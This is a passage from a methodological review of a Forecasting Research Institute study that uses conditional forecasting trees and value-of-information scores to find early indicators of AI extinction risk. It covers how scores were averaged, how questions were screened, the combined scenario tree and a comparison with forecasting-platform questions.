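Respondents gave P(U) at the start of the survey, then P(c) and P(U|c) for each indicator question. They didn't have to give P(U|not c), their forecast if the event fails to happen, because it follows from the other three:

P(U|not c) = (P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)) / (1 − P(c))

This saves respondents a question, but it works only if their answer for P(U) exceeds P(U|c) × P(c), the chance that the event and extinction both happen. This condition limits how much an event can raise a forecast.

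Suppose a skeptic puts extinction at 0.1%, gives some AI disaster a 5% chance, and puts extinction at 10% if the disaster happens. These answers contradict each other, though each sounds reasonable on its own. 5% of 10% is 0.5%, five times the skeptic's total for extinction, and the formula gives an impossible −0.42% for P(U|not c). The skeptic could fix this by raising P(U) above 0.5%, lowering P(c) below 1%, or lowering P(U|c) below 2%. Only the skeptic can say which number was wrong, so a researcher shouldn't correct the answers for them.

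McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters often failed this check at first, which they attribute to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. The survey prompted these forecasters to revise their answers, and FRI later contacted anyone whose answers still failed. Respondents apparently couldn't make the first of the three repairs, because the software didn't let them go back to their opening forecast.

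The check catches only impossible answers, so a careless but possible answer is still used in the score. Researchers can test answers more thoroughly by also asking for P(U|not c) and checking whether all four numbers are consistent. FRI's software package for these calculations, *voivod*, has one function for surveys that collect three numbers and another for those that collect four.

### From probabilities to value of information

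The value of information (VOI) of a question is the amount by which a person can expect its answer to reduce their uncertainty about U. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. For a forecast p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, for a forecast of 50%, and falls toward zero as the forecast approaches 0% or 100%. VOI is the entropy of today's forecast minus the average entropy of the two possible later ones, weighted by their chances:

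VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(c) × H(P(U|c)) + P(not c) × H(P(U|not c))]

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models come up with indicator questions, uses the same definition but estimates VOI from prediction-market prices instead of people's stated probabilities. If a forecaster's score on U is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, VOI is also how much they should expect that score to improve if they learn the answer to c first.

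The earlier forecaster puts U at 2% and c at 25%, and would move U to 5% after a "yes" or 1% after a "no". The entropy of the current forecast is 0.141 bits. The average entropy after learning the answer is 0.132 bits, so the VOI is about 0.009 bits.

That number is hard to interpret and isn't comparable between people. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.25%, the skeptical superforecasters' average, has only 0.025 bits of uncertainty to begin with, while someone who puts it at 16.8%, the concerned experts' average, has 0.65 bits. A question whose answer would settle for the skeptic whether extinction was coming would therefore have a lower VOI than one that removed a twentieth of the expert's uncertainty.

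FRI therefore divides VOI by the entropy of P(U), which is the most that anyone could learn about U. The result is the percentage of maximum VOI, or POM VOI:

POM VOI = VOI / H(P(U))

A question that settled U would score 100%, and one that left the forecast unchanged would score 0%. The question in the example scores 6.5%, which is high by the standards of FRI's study, where the superforecasters' best question averaged 6.34%. McCaslin and colleagues developed POM VOI only after collecting the data, so respondents couldn't have aimed for a high score on it.

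### How a very unlikely event can get a high score

The question "Administrative disempowerment warning shot" is about AI freezing assets or blocking votes by 2030. One superforecaster's answers about it gave a POM VOI of 25%. The table compares these answers with figures for a made-up question that has a 50% chance of a "yes".

| | Administrative disempowerment (actual answers) | Even-chance question (made up) |
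|---|---|---|
| P(U) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| P(c) | 0.5% | 50% |
| P(U\|c) | 10% | 0.15% |
| P(U\|not c) | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Entropy now | 0.0114 bits | 0.0114 bits |
| Average entropy after the answer | 0.0085 bits | 0.0112 bits |
| VOI | 0.0029 bits | 0.0002 bits |
| POM VOI | 25% | 1.7% |

A "no" to either question would halve the forecast, to 0.05%. The respondent is almost sure that the answer to the disempowerment question will be "no", yet that question scores 15 times as high as the even-chance question. More than nine-tenths of its score comes from the possibility of a "yes", which the respondent gives a 1-in-200 chance but which would multiply the forecast by 100.

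The formula gives a reasonable result here. If AI locking people out of their bank accounts really would raise someone's forecast of extinction from one in a thousand to one in ten, they have good reason to watch for it. But the score depends heavily on P(c), which is very small. If the same person had put P(c) at 0.25%, the POM VOI would have been 12%, and at 0.9% it would have been 50%. Few people can tell by reflection whether an event they have never seen has a 1 in 400 or a 1 in 110 chance of happening, yet the second estimate makes the score about four times as high.

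The example also shows why VOI has to average over both answers. If the event happened, this respondent would learn a great deal but become less certain about extinction, since a forecast of 10% has far more entropy (0.469 bits) than one of 0.1%. FRI's calculation avoids this apparent paradox by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new forecast is from the old one and is never negative. For a "yes", the divergence is 0.53 bits even though entropy rises by 0.46 bits. A footnote by McCaslin and colleagues mistakenly equates the divergence with the fall in entropy for a "yes" alone. This doesn't affect FRI's scores because, as Dai and colleagues show, the two give the same VOI once averaged over "yes" and "no".

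Dai and colleagues describe several alternatives to entropy for measuring a question's usefulness, and point out that different measures can rank the same questions differently. Measures that use only the likelihood ratio, for example, ignore how probable the event is. Another measure, "impact", is the average number of percentage points the forecast would move in either direction. The disempowerment question has only about twice the impact of the even-chance question. Researchers who care about percentage points might reasonably prefer impact. FRI's choice of entropy makes more sense for rare catastrophes, where the difference between 0.1% and 1% matters much more than the difference between 50% and 51%.

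FRI also calculated each question's *value of discrimination* (VOD), which is how much closer together two people's forecasts of U should be, on average, once both know the answer. VOD is their current disagreement minus their expected disagreement afterward, which FRI calculated using a compromise between their two estimates of P(c). It is negative if the answer is expected to leave them further apart.

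### Combining the scores of several people

FRI calculates POM VOI for each person and then takes the mean. In a group of eight, one person can determine the result. The disempowerment question averaged 3.55% among the superforecasters, the highest score for any 2030 question. Without the respondent whose score was 25%, the average would be about 0.5%.

The same person accounts for almost all of the question's average relative risk of 13. That respondent would become 100 times as worried about extinction if the event happened, while the other seven superforecasters had an average relative risk of about 1. Three of those seven wouldn't change their forecast at all, and one would lower it.

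McCaslin and colleagues knew this but kept the average. They checked the respondent's individual answers and concluded that they looked genuine, not the result of a misplaced decimal point. They also argue that in such a small group, an apparent outlier may represent a real faction in the wider population, which a median would hide completely. This is a good argument if the aim is to find events that would change *somebody's* mind, but it requires the respondent to hold the opinion consistently.

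The data allow a partial check, because the superforecasters had rated most of the questions two months earlier in a much quicker survey. Based on the same respondent's answers in that survey, the disempowerment question scored only 1.8%, while "Extinction-level pathogens feasible" scored 43%. The pathogen question then fell to 1.2% in the main survey. FRI had finished writing that question between the two surveys, which might explain the fall, but it hadn't changed the disempowerment question. This looks more like one person with unstable estimates of very small probabilities than a faction worried about administrative disempowerment.

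The superforecasters' top question overall, "AI causing deaths, ineffectual response", better supports the faction argument. Its high average also came from a single respondent, but this happened in both surveys, with averages of 6.82% and 6.34%. Someone in the group seems to have a settled view that such a disaster would be very informative.

FRI reports two other statistics to show how much a ranking depends on a few people. One is the z-score, the number of standard deviations between a person's score for a question and that person's average score. It keeps people who give every question a high score from dominating the ranking. By this measure, the pathogen question comes first among the superforecasters' 2030 questions. Nobody scored it above 5.2% in the main survey, but more people agreed that it was informative.

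The z-scores matter more for the experts because each of them rated only a few randomly chosen questions. A question could otherwise do well simply because it went to people who would change their forecasts a lot in response to anything. The correction is rough, though, because an expert who rated three questions has an average and a standard deviation calculated from three numbers. The z-scores also discard the size of the change, so even someone whose forecast would barely change in response to any question gives a high z-score to the one that would change it most. "High AI investment, low safety indicators", about a world that spends heavily on AI while neglecting a very hard alignment problem, had the superforecasters' highest average z-score, but its average POM VOI was only 0.54%.

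The other statistic, "pairwise wins", is how often each question beat the others when FRI resampled the answers many times in a simulation. "Power-seeking behavior warning shot" won 87% of its comparisons with other later-dated questions. "AI causing deaths, ineffectual response" won only 67%, although its average POM VOI was four times as high. If FRI sampled with replacement, as is usual, any given person would be missing from about a third of the samples. A question whose high average depends on one person would tend to lose in the samples without that person.

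Neither statistic can make up for having so few respondents. After correcting for the number of comparisons, FRI found no statistically significant difference between any two questions' average scores in either group. The exact order of the questions therefore means little, even within one group's ranking.

### Cutting the list from 75 questions to 13

FRI wanted respondents to spend about 20 minutes on each question. At that rate, 75 questions would take 25 hours per person, so FRI first had to shorten the list.

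The eight skeptical superforecasters gave *short-fuse forecasts*, snap judgments of P(c) and P(U|c) made in about a minute per question. In place of the concerned experts, FRI used five stand-ins, colleagues or collaborators with enough experience of concerned experts to guess how they would answer. The stand-ins picked and ranked their top ten questions for each of the three stages of the trees, and gave short-fuse forecasts only for those.

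FRI then chose eleven of its own questions, using a different criterion for each place to keep the list varied. It added two popular questions from Metaculus for comparison.

| Reason for inclusion | Resolving by 2030 | Resolving later |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' highest VOI | Extinction-level pathogens feasible | Power-seeking behavior warning shot |
| Stand-ins' top two | Deep learning revenue; AI arms race, multipolar result | AI CEOs / research productivity; High AI investment, low safety indicators |
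| Highest VOD between the groups | Administrative disempowerment warning shot | No aligned AGI |
| Fairly high VOI for both groups | Deceptive AI warning shot | None |
| Random pick from questions in the bottom half for both groups | AI autonomous purchasing | Less prosocial behavior / failing institutions |
| Popular on Metaculus | A bet on whether a computer will pass a Turing test | Human-machine intelligence parity |

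The random picks were a sensible precaution. Those two questions should have done badly in the main survey if the screening worked. If they did well, FRI would know it might have thrown away good questions.

At this stage, FRI ranked the superforecasters' questions by *median* VOI, whereas the main results use the average of POM VOI. A median doesn't reflect how extreme one person's answer is, which probably explains why FRI cut "AI causing deaths, ineffectual response", even though it had the highest average among the later questions for which McCaslin and colleagues report both rounds. FRI restored it in a follow-up survey, along with another question it had cut, about AI in nuclear weapons systems. The question about AI causing deaths then received the superforecasters' highest average POM VOI.

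All eight superforecasters received all 13 questions. The experts had less time, so they could choose to rate either three or six randomly selected questions. As a result, only four to six experts rated each question.

### Whether the one-minute scores held up

Since the same superforecasters took part in both rounds, their quick answers can be compared with their slower ones. For the 2030 questions, the average POM VOI in each round was:

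| Question | About 1 minute (rank) | About 20 minutes (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment warning shot | 0.26% (4) | 3.55% (1) |
| Deep learning revenue | 0% (7) | 1.68% (2) |
| Extinction-level pathogens feasible | 7.84% (1) | 1.37% (3) |
| Deceptive AI warning shot | 1.32% (3) | 0.98% (4) |
| AI involvement in nuclear arms | 1.66% (2) | 0.68% (5) |
| AI arms race, multipolar result | 0.12% (5) | 0.26% (6) |
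| AI autonomous purchasing | 0.0002% (6) | 0.02% (7) |

Across all respondents and 2030 questions, the correlation between the two rounds was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.31. For practical purposes, a person's quick score for a question didn't help predict their slower one. Two people were consistent, with correlations above 0.8. Five had correlations close to zero or slightly negative, and the eighth person's quick answers were missing.

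A team that kept only the three questions with the highest one-minute averages would have dropped the two that later came first and second. FRI's main survey included the disempowerment question because of its VOD. It included "Deep learning revenue", about whether revenue from this kind of AI will double every two years, because the stand-ins liked it.

The quick round was better at spotting weak questions. The two at the bottom of the 20-minute ranking had also scored very low in the one-minute round. But "Deep learning revenue" scored even lower, because every superforecaster with recorded answers gave it exactly zero. Respondents had a minute to read a question, estimate its probability and work out what it would mean for extinction in 2100, so the easiest answer was to leave the extinction forecast unchanged. A zero in a quick survey may only mean that the respondent didn't have time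 to see the connection.

For the questions with later dates, the correlation between the two rounds was 0.99, mostly because of a few very large scores. If nearly all the scores are close to zero and one person gives the same question a huge score in both rounds, the correlation will be close to 1 however much the small scores change. Apart from the two highest-scoring questions, every later question averaged less than 1% in both rounds, and the correlations for those questions were only 0.1 to 0.4. The one-minute round was therefore enough to identify the two strongest later questions, but not to rank the rest.

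The probabilities behind the scores were also unstable. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between rounds was 0.37 for P(c) and 0.2 for P(U|c). For the later questions, it was 0.5 for P(c) but 0.92 for P(U|c). When people took more time, they tended to think the events were more likely. The median P(c) rose from 12% to 23% for the 2030 questions and from 10% to 25% for the later ones.

Not all of this is random error. In the two months between the rounds, news about AI could have changed people's minds, and FRI revised the wording of a few questions. But news can't easily explain why five people's scores for the 2030 questions were unrelated to their earlier ones while the strongest later questions kept their ranks. The 20-minute scores may be better than the one-minute scores, but without a third round we can't tell how much two careful ratings by the same person would differ.

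### Whether the stand-ins could predict the experts

The stand-ins did worst on the 2030 questions. McCaslin and colleagues report a strong negative correlation between the stand-ins' ratings and the experts' average POM VOI, so the experts tended to find the stand-ins' preferred questions less informative. "AI autonomous purchasing", which FRI had picked at random from the bottom half, came second among the experts' 2030 questions. The stand-ins did moderately well on the later questions, with a positive correlation of about 0.4.

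These correlations cover only a handful of questions, and each question was rated by only four to six experts, so the experts' averages are imprecise. This imprecision, rather than the stand-ins' misunderstanding of the experts, may explain some of the mismatch. Still, the stand-ins' choices didn't reliably predict which questions these experts would value, and McCaslin and colleagues conclude that many of the discarded 2030 questions might have scored higher than the average question in the survey.

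Anyone who copies this procedure should therefore be reluctant to discard a question after one quick round. It would be safer to ask real members of each group, even if each sees only five or ten questions, than to ask colleagues to imagine their answers. The screening should also use the same statistic as the final ranking, because otherwise a question can be screened out for the same reason it would have ranked first. More than two randomly chosen rejects should go through to the main survey, since they are the only direct evidence of what the screening missed.

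In FRI's study, 62 of the 75 questions never received a 20-minute rating. "AI causing deaths, ineffectual response" is the superforecasters' best question among the 13 interview questions they rated carefully, but one of the other 62 may well be better.

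## Joining the best questions into one tree

The relative risks that FRI's surveys produced for each question can't be combined into a tree by multiplying them together. The skeptical superforecasters' averages were 13.4 for "Administrative disempowerment warning shot", 1.9 for "Extinction-level pathogens feasible", 23.2 for "AI causing deaths, ineffectual response" and 2.4 for "Power-seeking behavior warning shot". The product is about 1,400, which would raise the group's forecast of extinction from 0.25% to more than 350%. When FRI asked the superforecasters about the four events together, their answers implied a multiplier of 10.7.

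### Why separate ratings don't combine

Part of this gap comes from the way FRI averaged the ratios, but multiplying them would be unreliable even with one person's figures. The earlier forecaster puts U at 2%, gives an event a 25% chance and would raise the forecast to 5% if it happened. If a second event has the same three numbers, the forecast after both events depends on how they are related, which the separate ratings don't show. If the two always happen together, the forecast after both is still 5%. If they are related only through their link to extinction, it rises to about 12%, because each event is about 2.6 times as likely in a world headed for extinction as in any other.

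FRI's questions probably overlap in this way. If an AI system killed a million people against everyone's wishes, its developers would very likely try to shut it down, and it might well have interfered with weapons or infrastructure first. Someone who already knew about the deaths would learn little from the answer to the power-seeking question.

Two questions can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. As an extreme example, suppose U happens exactly when two fair coins land the same way up. Seeing one coin leaves the forecast at 50%, so each question scores zero, but seeing both coins settles U. McCaslin and colleagues similarly note that when a question joins several conditions, nobody can work out their combined value without knowing how they are related.

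The direct solution is to ask about every combination of answers, but n yes-or-no questions produce 2ⁿ scenarios. For each scenario, respondents must judge how likely it is and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Four questions give 16 scenarios and 32 judgments. All 13 questions in the main survey would have given 8,192 scenarios, and at one minute per judgment each respondent would have needed about 270 hours. The average scenario would also have had a probability of about 0.01%, and the superforecasters' estimates of small probabilities had already proved unstable.

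Builders of Bayesian networks have the same problem and have tried shortcuts. *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* (2009) recommends asking experts about only one influence at a time. Another is the "noisy-OR" model, which assumes that each cause has its own independent chance of producing the effect, so an expert needs to give only one number per cause. If one cause would produce the effect 10% of the time and another 20%, the two together produce it 28% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). But as *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* points out, the influences on an event rarely act independently, so the model would assume an answer to the question that a conditional tree is supposed to investigate. *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* (2025) still describes a practical need to ask less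 of experts.

### Four questions and sixteen scenarios

FRI asked about every combination but used only four questions. It chose them mainly by their average POM VOI and z-scores among the superforecasters. "High AI investment, low safety indicators" would have taken fourth place on z-scores alone, but FRI instead chose the power-seeking question, which had a nearly equal z-score and did better on the other measures.

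Only the superforecasters took part, because FRI considered the task too laborious for the experts. Seven of the eight responded, between February and May 2024. Each received a spreadsheet with links to the full questions and their earlier forecasts of U, of the four events, and of U given each event. The sixteen scenarios appeared below these, in blocks shown in random order. Each scenario had a code of ones and zeros, such as 1-1-0-0, which meant the first two events happened and the last two didn't.

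For each scenario, the respondent entered P(scenario) and P(U|scenario). The sixteen scenarios cover every possible outcome and can't overlap, so FRI made sure that each person's probabilities for them added up to 100%. It also showed each respondent the forecast of U that their answers implied:

P(U) = sum over all scenarios of P(scenario) × P(U|scenario)

This extends the two-way average from the start of the method to sixteen possibilities. A person who had put extinction at 0.1% might find that their scenarios added up to 0.5%, and would then have to decide which figure to believe. Respondents could also revise their forecasts for the individual questions.

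Once the sixteen rows are complete, the tree can be drawn without further judgments. FRI could find the chance that both the pathogen event and the mass-death event happen by adding the probabilities of the four scenarios that contain both. The forecast of U for that branch is the average of the forecasts in those four scenarios, weighted by their probabilities. FRI combined scenarios this way to publish a simplified tree with just these two questions, alongside the full one.

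### What the superforecasters' tree shows

The table gives the main results. The report states some only as multiples of the starting forecast, so the percentages marked "about" are calculated from those multiples.

| What happens | Forecast of extinction by 2100 | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known yet | 0.94% | 1 |
| Pathogens feasible and mass deaths | 6.21% | 6.6 |
| Neither of those two | About 0.5% | About 0.5 |
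| All four events | About 10% | 10.7 |
| None of the four | About 0.3% | 0.3 |

The superforecasters put the chance of both feasible pathogens and mass deaths at 2.82%. Multiplying this by 6.21%, the chance of extinction if both happen, gives 0.18%, which is nearly a fifth of all the extinction risk in the tree. Ruling out that combination would lower the forecast only from 0.94% to about 0.79%.

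The superforecasters seem to have seen little connection between the two events. In the earlier surveys, they put the pathogen event at 39% and the mass-death event at 6%. If the events were unrelated, both would happen about 2.3% of the time, which is close to the tree's 2.82%. This comparison is rough, because people may have changed their forecasts in the meantime and FRI didn't average the two earlier figures in the same way.

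If none of the four events happens, almost a third of the original risk remains. The latest of the four deadlines is 2050, which leaves half a century for extinction to occur in some other way. Even if all four happen, the superforecasters' forecast of about 10% is below the 16.8% that the concerned experts gave without knowing any of the answers.

### Why the tree starts at 0.94%

The same superforecasters had averaged 0.25% in the main survey in July 2023. By the time of the combinations survey, one had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five hadn't changed their forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that these two may have changed their minds because of events in the intervening months or because they had thought through the scenarios. The second explanation would be a problem for the method, because fifteen of the sixteen scenarios contain at least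 one alarming event, and picturing them one after another might make extinction seem more likely even if the respondent has learned nothing new.

The two increases probably don't account for the whole difference. Eight forecasts averaging 0.25% add up to 2%, and the increases bring the total to 5.5%. Even if the person who dropped out had forecast zero, the remaining seven would average only about 0.8%.

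The rest probably comes from the way FRI combined the answers. It averaged P(scenario) across people, separately averaged P(U|scenario), and then multiplied the two averages. This can produce a forecast higher than anyone's. For example, suppose two people see a risk of extinction in only one scenario:

| | P(scenario) | P(U\|scenario) | Implied P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
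| Second person | 1% | 40% | 0.4% |
| Separate averages | 10.5% | 20.5% | 2.15% |

The combined forecast of 2.15% is more than five times the more worried person's forecast because it uses one person's belief that the scenario is likely and the other's belief that it would be deadly.

A safer procedure is to calculate each person's probability that the scenario *and* extinction both happen, then average those probabilities. In the example, that average is 0.3%. Dividing it by the average P(scenario) gives a P(U|scenario) of 2.9%. The tree then starts at 0.3%, the true average of the two forecasts. FRI has published the survey data, so other researchers could redraw the tree this way.

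One person would still have a very large influence on the result. A forecast of 4.2% contributes 0.6 percentage points to a seven-person average, and the other six can't have averaged much more than 0.2%. A tree for those six alone would start from a far lower probability, and its branches might be quite different.

### Two ways to average a multiplier

In FRI's table of rated questions, "AI causing deaths, ineffectual response" multiplies the risk of extinction by 23. In the tree, the same event together with feasible pathogens multiplies it by only 6.6. Comparing the two figures directly could lead a reader to the implausible conclusion that having the technology to make an extinction-level virus lowers the risk of extinction after an AI disaster.

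The figures differ mainly because FRI calculated them differently. For the table, it worked out each person's relative risk and averaged the results. For the tree, it averaged the forecasts first and then divided one average by the other. Suppose one person's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 10% after some event, while another's would stay at 1%. Their relative risks are 100 and 1, which average 50.5. But their average forecast rises from 0.55% to 5.5%, which gives a relative risk of only 10.

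An average of ratios depends heavily on people who start very low, because they have the most room to multiply their forecasts. For the mass-death question, seven people's relative risks averaged 23.2. If six of those were about 1, the seventh must have been over 150. A ratio of averages depends more on people with high forecasts, who contribute most of the percentage points. Since each branch of the group's tree shows an average forecast, a ratio of averages is the right multiplier to print beside it.

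### Why the experts' diagram isn't a tree

FRI also drew a tree-like diagram for the concerned experts, with one question for each date: administrative disempowerment by 2030, a power-seeking warning shot by 2050, and no aligned AGI by 2070. But nobody asked the experts what they would forecast if two of the events happened, or how likely the second would be after the first.

The diagram shows three separate comparisons, each based on a different set of experts, because each expert rated only three or six questions. To put the comparisons on a common scale, FRI multiplied the whole group's average forecast of about 17% by the average relative risk for each question. The disempowerment event multiplies the forecast by 1.9, to roughly 32%. If there is no power-seeking warning shot, the multiplier is 0.6 and the forecast drops to about 10%. These figures apply averages of ratios to an average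 forecast, so they have the same problem as the previous example.

The experts' forecasts don't support any figure for the chance of extinction if all three questions get the alarming answer. A reader who followed those answers as a path would multiply the starting forecast by 1.9, 1.4 and 1.5 and get 67%. When one reader questioned the diagram, the Forecasting Research Institute replied that it was wary of reading too much into any particular number from so few experts.

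Three yes-or-no questions give only eight scenarios, so a true tree for the experts would have been feasible in principle, but their time was the obstacle. McCaslin and colleagues found experts willing to be interviewed but much less enthusiastic about rating questions. The public versions of the questions don't provide a tree either. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* has forecasts of extinction for the "yes" and "no" answers to each question separately, and hardly anyone has traded on them. More trading would still not produce forecasts for combinations of answers.

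### Whether everyone should share one tree

All seven superforecasters worked through the same four questions, which came from interviews with other people. Molly Hickman, who co-wrote FRI's study, and Rajashree Agrawal see a problem with this kind of approach. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Hickman, 2025), which describes their joint work, argues that people often disagree because they think with different "primitives", the basic concepts they use to build their picture of a subject.

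Their example has two forecasters, Arjun and Bernice, who consider the same two questions about how governments would handle different crises. Arjun thinks in terms of a general "institutional competence", so he can mostly predict one answer from the other. Bernice thinks a government could handle one crisis well and another badly, so she needs both answers. Whether two questions overlap therefore depends partly on the forecaster, and a shared tree will either include a question that is nearly redundant for Arjun or omit one that Bernice needs.

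A shared list can also miss somebody's main concern. In the project by Rosenberg and colleagues, concerned and skeptical participants looked for the sources of their disagreement. Hickman and Agrawal describe this as essentially asking people many conditional questions about the same outcome and comparing which ones mattered to whom. If a forecaster barely reacts to any of the questions, researchers can't tell whether nothing would change that person's mind or whether the list left out an event that would.

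Hickman and Agrawal propose that each person build their own tree and then make forecasts on the other's. Arjun would put his probabilities into Bernice's tree, and she would do the same with his. They could then see whether they disagree about how likely an event is, how much it matters, or how closely two events are connected. Either might also find an event in the other's tree that they had overlooked and add it to their own. Hickman and Agrawal expect this to be easier than starting from nothing, because people find it easier to correct a flawed model than to produce one.

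Hickman and Agrawal also treat inconsistent answers differently from FRI, which asked people to repair them. In their example, an expert first puts U at 10%, then forecasts U both for the case where a related event happens and for the case where it doesn't. The weighted average of these two forecasts is 13%. They take the difference as a sign that thinking about the event was informative, and they count it toward the question's score. That is reasonable if the aim is to help someone think, but it makes the score less useful for choosing what to watch. If the expert gave 13% in both cases, the question would still get a positive score, although its answer would not change the forecast.

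One drawback of the proposal is that trees with different questions can't be averaged into a single group forecast. It also hasn't been tested directly. Hickman and Agrawal tried some of their ideas at a 2023 forecasting conference, but that session compared the quality of individual questions and didn't test whether exchanging trees helped people understand each other. A group that needs one tree could still use part of the idea by letting each respondent replace one of the four shared questions with one of their own. There would still be sixteen scenarios, and researchers could see how much each person's forecast depends on something the shared list left out.

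## Are the questions better than those on forecasting platforms?

FRI took well over a year to interview 24 people, write dozens of questions and survey two groups, while anyone can take AI questions from a forecasting platform for free. McCaslin and colleagues accept that the method is useful only if its questions are substantially better than ones that take less work to get, so they had the skeptical superforecasters rate ten platform questions alongside 13 from the interviews. The interview questions scored much higher on average. But FRI had mostly picked them because they seemed likely to score well, and had picked the platform questions for their popularity.

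### How FRI chose the platform questions

FRI first collected 265 platform questions about AI that would resolve in 2027 or later. All but 12 came from Metaculus and Manifold, a site where people bet play money on the answers. FRI left out Manifold questions with fewer than 50 traders because many were duplicates or badly written.

FRI then chose ten questions, mainly by how many different people had forecast or traded on them. Counting forecasts or trades would have favored questions with a few very active users. FRI considered only yes-or-no questions and left out any directly about AI causing extinction. It also limited how many came from well-known writers such as Scott Alexander and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose questions seemed to be popular mainly because of who wrote them. The question with the most traders, 1,023, was whether AI will be able to make a high-quality film from a prompt in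 2028.

All eight superforecasters rated two of the platform questions in the main survey. In a follow-up, seven of them rated the other eight platform questions and two more interview questions.

### What the superforecasters' ratings showed

The table gives the average POM VOI for 14 of the 23 questions. POM VOI is the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that they expect a question's answer to remove.

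| Question | Source | Resolves by | Average POM VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causing deaths, ineffectual response | Interviews | 2050 | 6.34% |
| Administrative disempowerment warning shot | Interviews | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Deep learning revenue | Interviews | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Power-seeking behavior warning shot | Interviews | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Extinction-level pathogens feasible | Interviews | 2030 | 1.37% |
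| No aligned AGI | Interviews | 2070 | 0.37% |
| OpenAI says it has solved the alignment of superintelligence | Platforms | 2027 | 0.28% |
| Bet on whether a computer will pass a Turing test | Platforms | 2030 | 0.27% |
| Less prosocial behavior / failing institutions | Interviews (random pick) | 2050 | 0.26% |
| Brain emulation comes before other human-level AI | Platforms | 2060 | 0.23% |
| Human-machine intelligence parity | Platforms | 2040 | 0.14% |
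| AI autonomous purchasing | Interviews (random pick) | 2030 | 0.02% |
| AI makes a high-quality film | Platforms | 2028 | 0.00% |
| A language model beats a top chess player | Platforms | 2029 | 0.00% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions scored nine times as high on average as the platform questions (p = .025). If the two kinds of question were equally informative, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 40. Among later questions, the interview questions scored eleven times as high, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10). There were only ten later questions, and the one about mass deaths contributed two-thirds of the interview questions' total score.

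The evidence for the 2030 questions isn't especially strong either. FRI ran two of these comparisons, one for each period. The usual correction for two tests lowers the significance threshold from .05 to .025, so the result would be right at the threshold.

Despite the ratio of nine, learning the answer to an average question of either kind would leave a superforecaster almost as uncertain about extinction as before. The average 2030 interview question would remove about 1.2% of that uncertainty, compared with about 0.1% for the average platform question.

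Some platform questions scored poorly even though their answers were uncertain. The superforecasters gave a 43% chance that a computer will pass the Turing test in the bet, and a 53% chance that a machine will match human experts in an exam by 2040. But their average relative risks for these events were only 1.1 and 1.0, so a "yes" would hardly change their forecasts of extinction. Both questions are about what AI will be able to do, and someone who expects highly capable AI to be safe has little reason to be alarmed when it arrives.

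The superforecasters reacted in much the same way to "AI autonomous purchasing", an interview question about capabilities. They were more interested in questions about AI doing serious damage. Their two highest-scoring questions were both about this, but none of the ten platform questions were. FRI's collection of 265 included some, such as whether an AI malfunction will kill at least 100 people or do $1 billion of damage before 2032, but nobody rated them. So some of the gap may come from comparing questions about harm with questions about capabilities, and a platform question about harm might have scored well too.

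### How much of the advantage comes from screening

The 13 interview questions were not a fair sample of the 75, because most of them had done well in the one-minute round or with the experts' stand-ins. The eight superforecasters in the one-minute round were also the raters in the main comparison. If one of them had an unusually high opinion of a question, that opinion could raise the question's average enough to pass the screening, then raise its rating again in the main comparison.

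The best evidence about the rest of the pool comes from two interview questions that FRI picked at random from the bottom half, which scored 0.02% and 0.26%. The ten platform questions averaged 0.12%, so the interview questions FRI would normally have discarded look about as informative as popular platform questions. Two questions are too few to establish this, but their scores don't suggest that coming from an interview is enough to make a question informative.

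Screening questions by their one-minute scores may have raised the average, because those scores identified the weakest questions fairly well. But for the 2030 questions, one-minute scores barely predicted the later ones, which suggests that the chosen questions were close to a random sample of the pool and that the ninefold advantage came from the interviews. Settling this would require careful ratings for more of the 62 interview questions that never got them.

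A fairer test would have screened the platform questions too. At one minute each, a rater could rate all 265 in about four and a half hours. FRI could then have compared the best of them with the best of the 75, or random draws from both pools. The first comparison would be more useful to a policymaker who wants a short list of things to watch, and the second to someone deciding whether to pay for interviews.

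### The effect of one respondent

The ratio for 2030 also depends heavily on the superforecaster whose POM VOI for the disempowerment question was 25%. FRI doesn't report the ratio without that rating, but it can be estimated from the rounded averages in FRI's table. The seven interview questions for 2030 average 1.22% and the six platform questions average 0.12%, a ratio of about ten. FRI reports nine, and the difference is presumably due to rounding. Without that rating, the disempowerment question's average falls from 3.55% to about 0.5%, the interview average falls to 0.78%, and the ratio falls to about six and a half.

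For later questions, the same kind of calculation gives a ratio of 12 instead of FRI's 11. The ratio falls to 4.6 without the mass-death question, whose high score is also due to one person.

These are still large differences, and they don't come only from extreme answers to one or two questions. The middle-ranked interview question for 2030, "Deceptive AI warning shot", scored 0.98%, more than three times the score of the best platform question. So the superforecasters found most of these interview questions more informative than the popular ones, though how many times more informative is much less certain.

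### The experts' ratings

FRI bases its claim on the superforecasters alone. The concerned experts rated only two platform questions. They ranked the Turing test bet last of 13, at 0.15%, but ranked the popular Metaculus question on human-machine parity third, at 4.19%. Only "No aligned AGI" and "High AI investment, low safety indicators" scored higher. The parity question scored above those about AI shutting people out of their bank accounts (1.26%) and developers shutting down a power-seeking AI (3.00%).

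Only four experts rated the parity question, so its exact rank means little. But the experts' published scores average about 3.1% for the eleven interview questions and 2.2% for the two platform questions, a ratio of 1.4. Two platform questions are too few for a firm conclusion, but the scores show that the superforecasters' ninefold ratio may not hold for people who are more worried about AI. Interviews with such people produced most of the questions.

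Unlike typical skeptics, the superforecasters had spent weeks discussing AI risk with concerned experts in FRI's adversarial collaboration before the main survey. Those discussions may have helped them see why an expert would care about an event such as a failure of alignment. Forecasters without that preparation might find the same questions less informative.

### What FRI says in its defense

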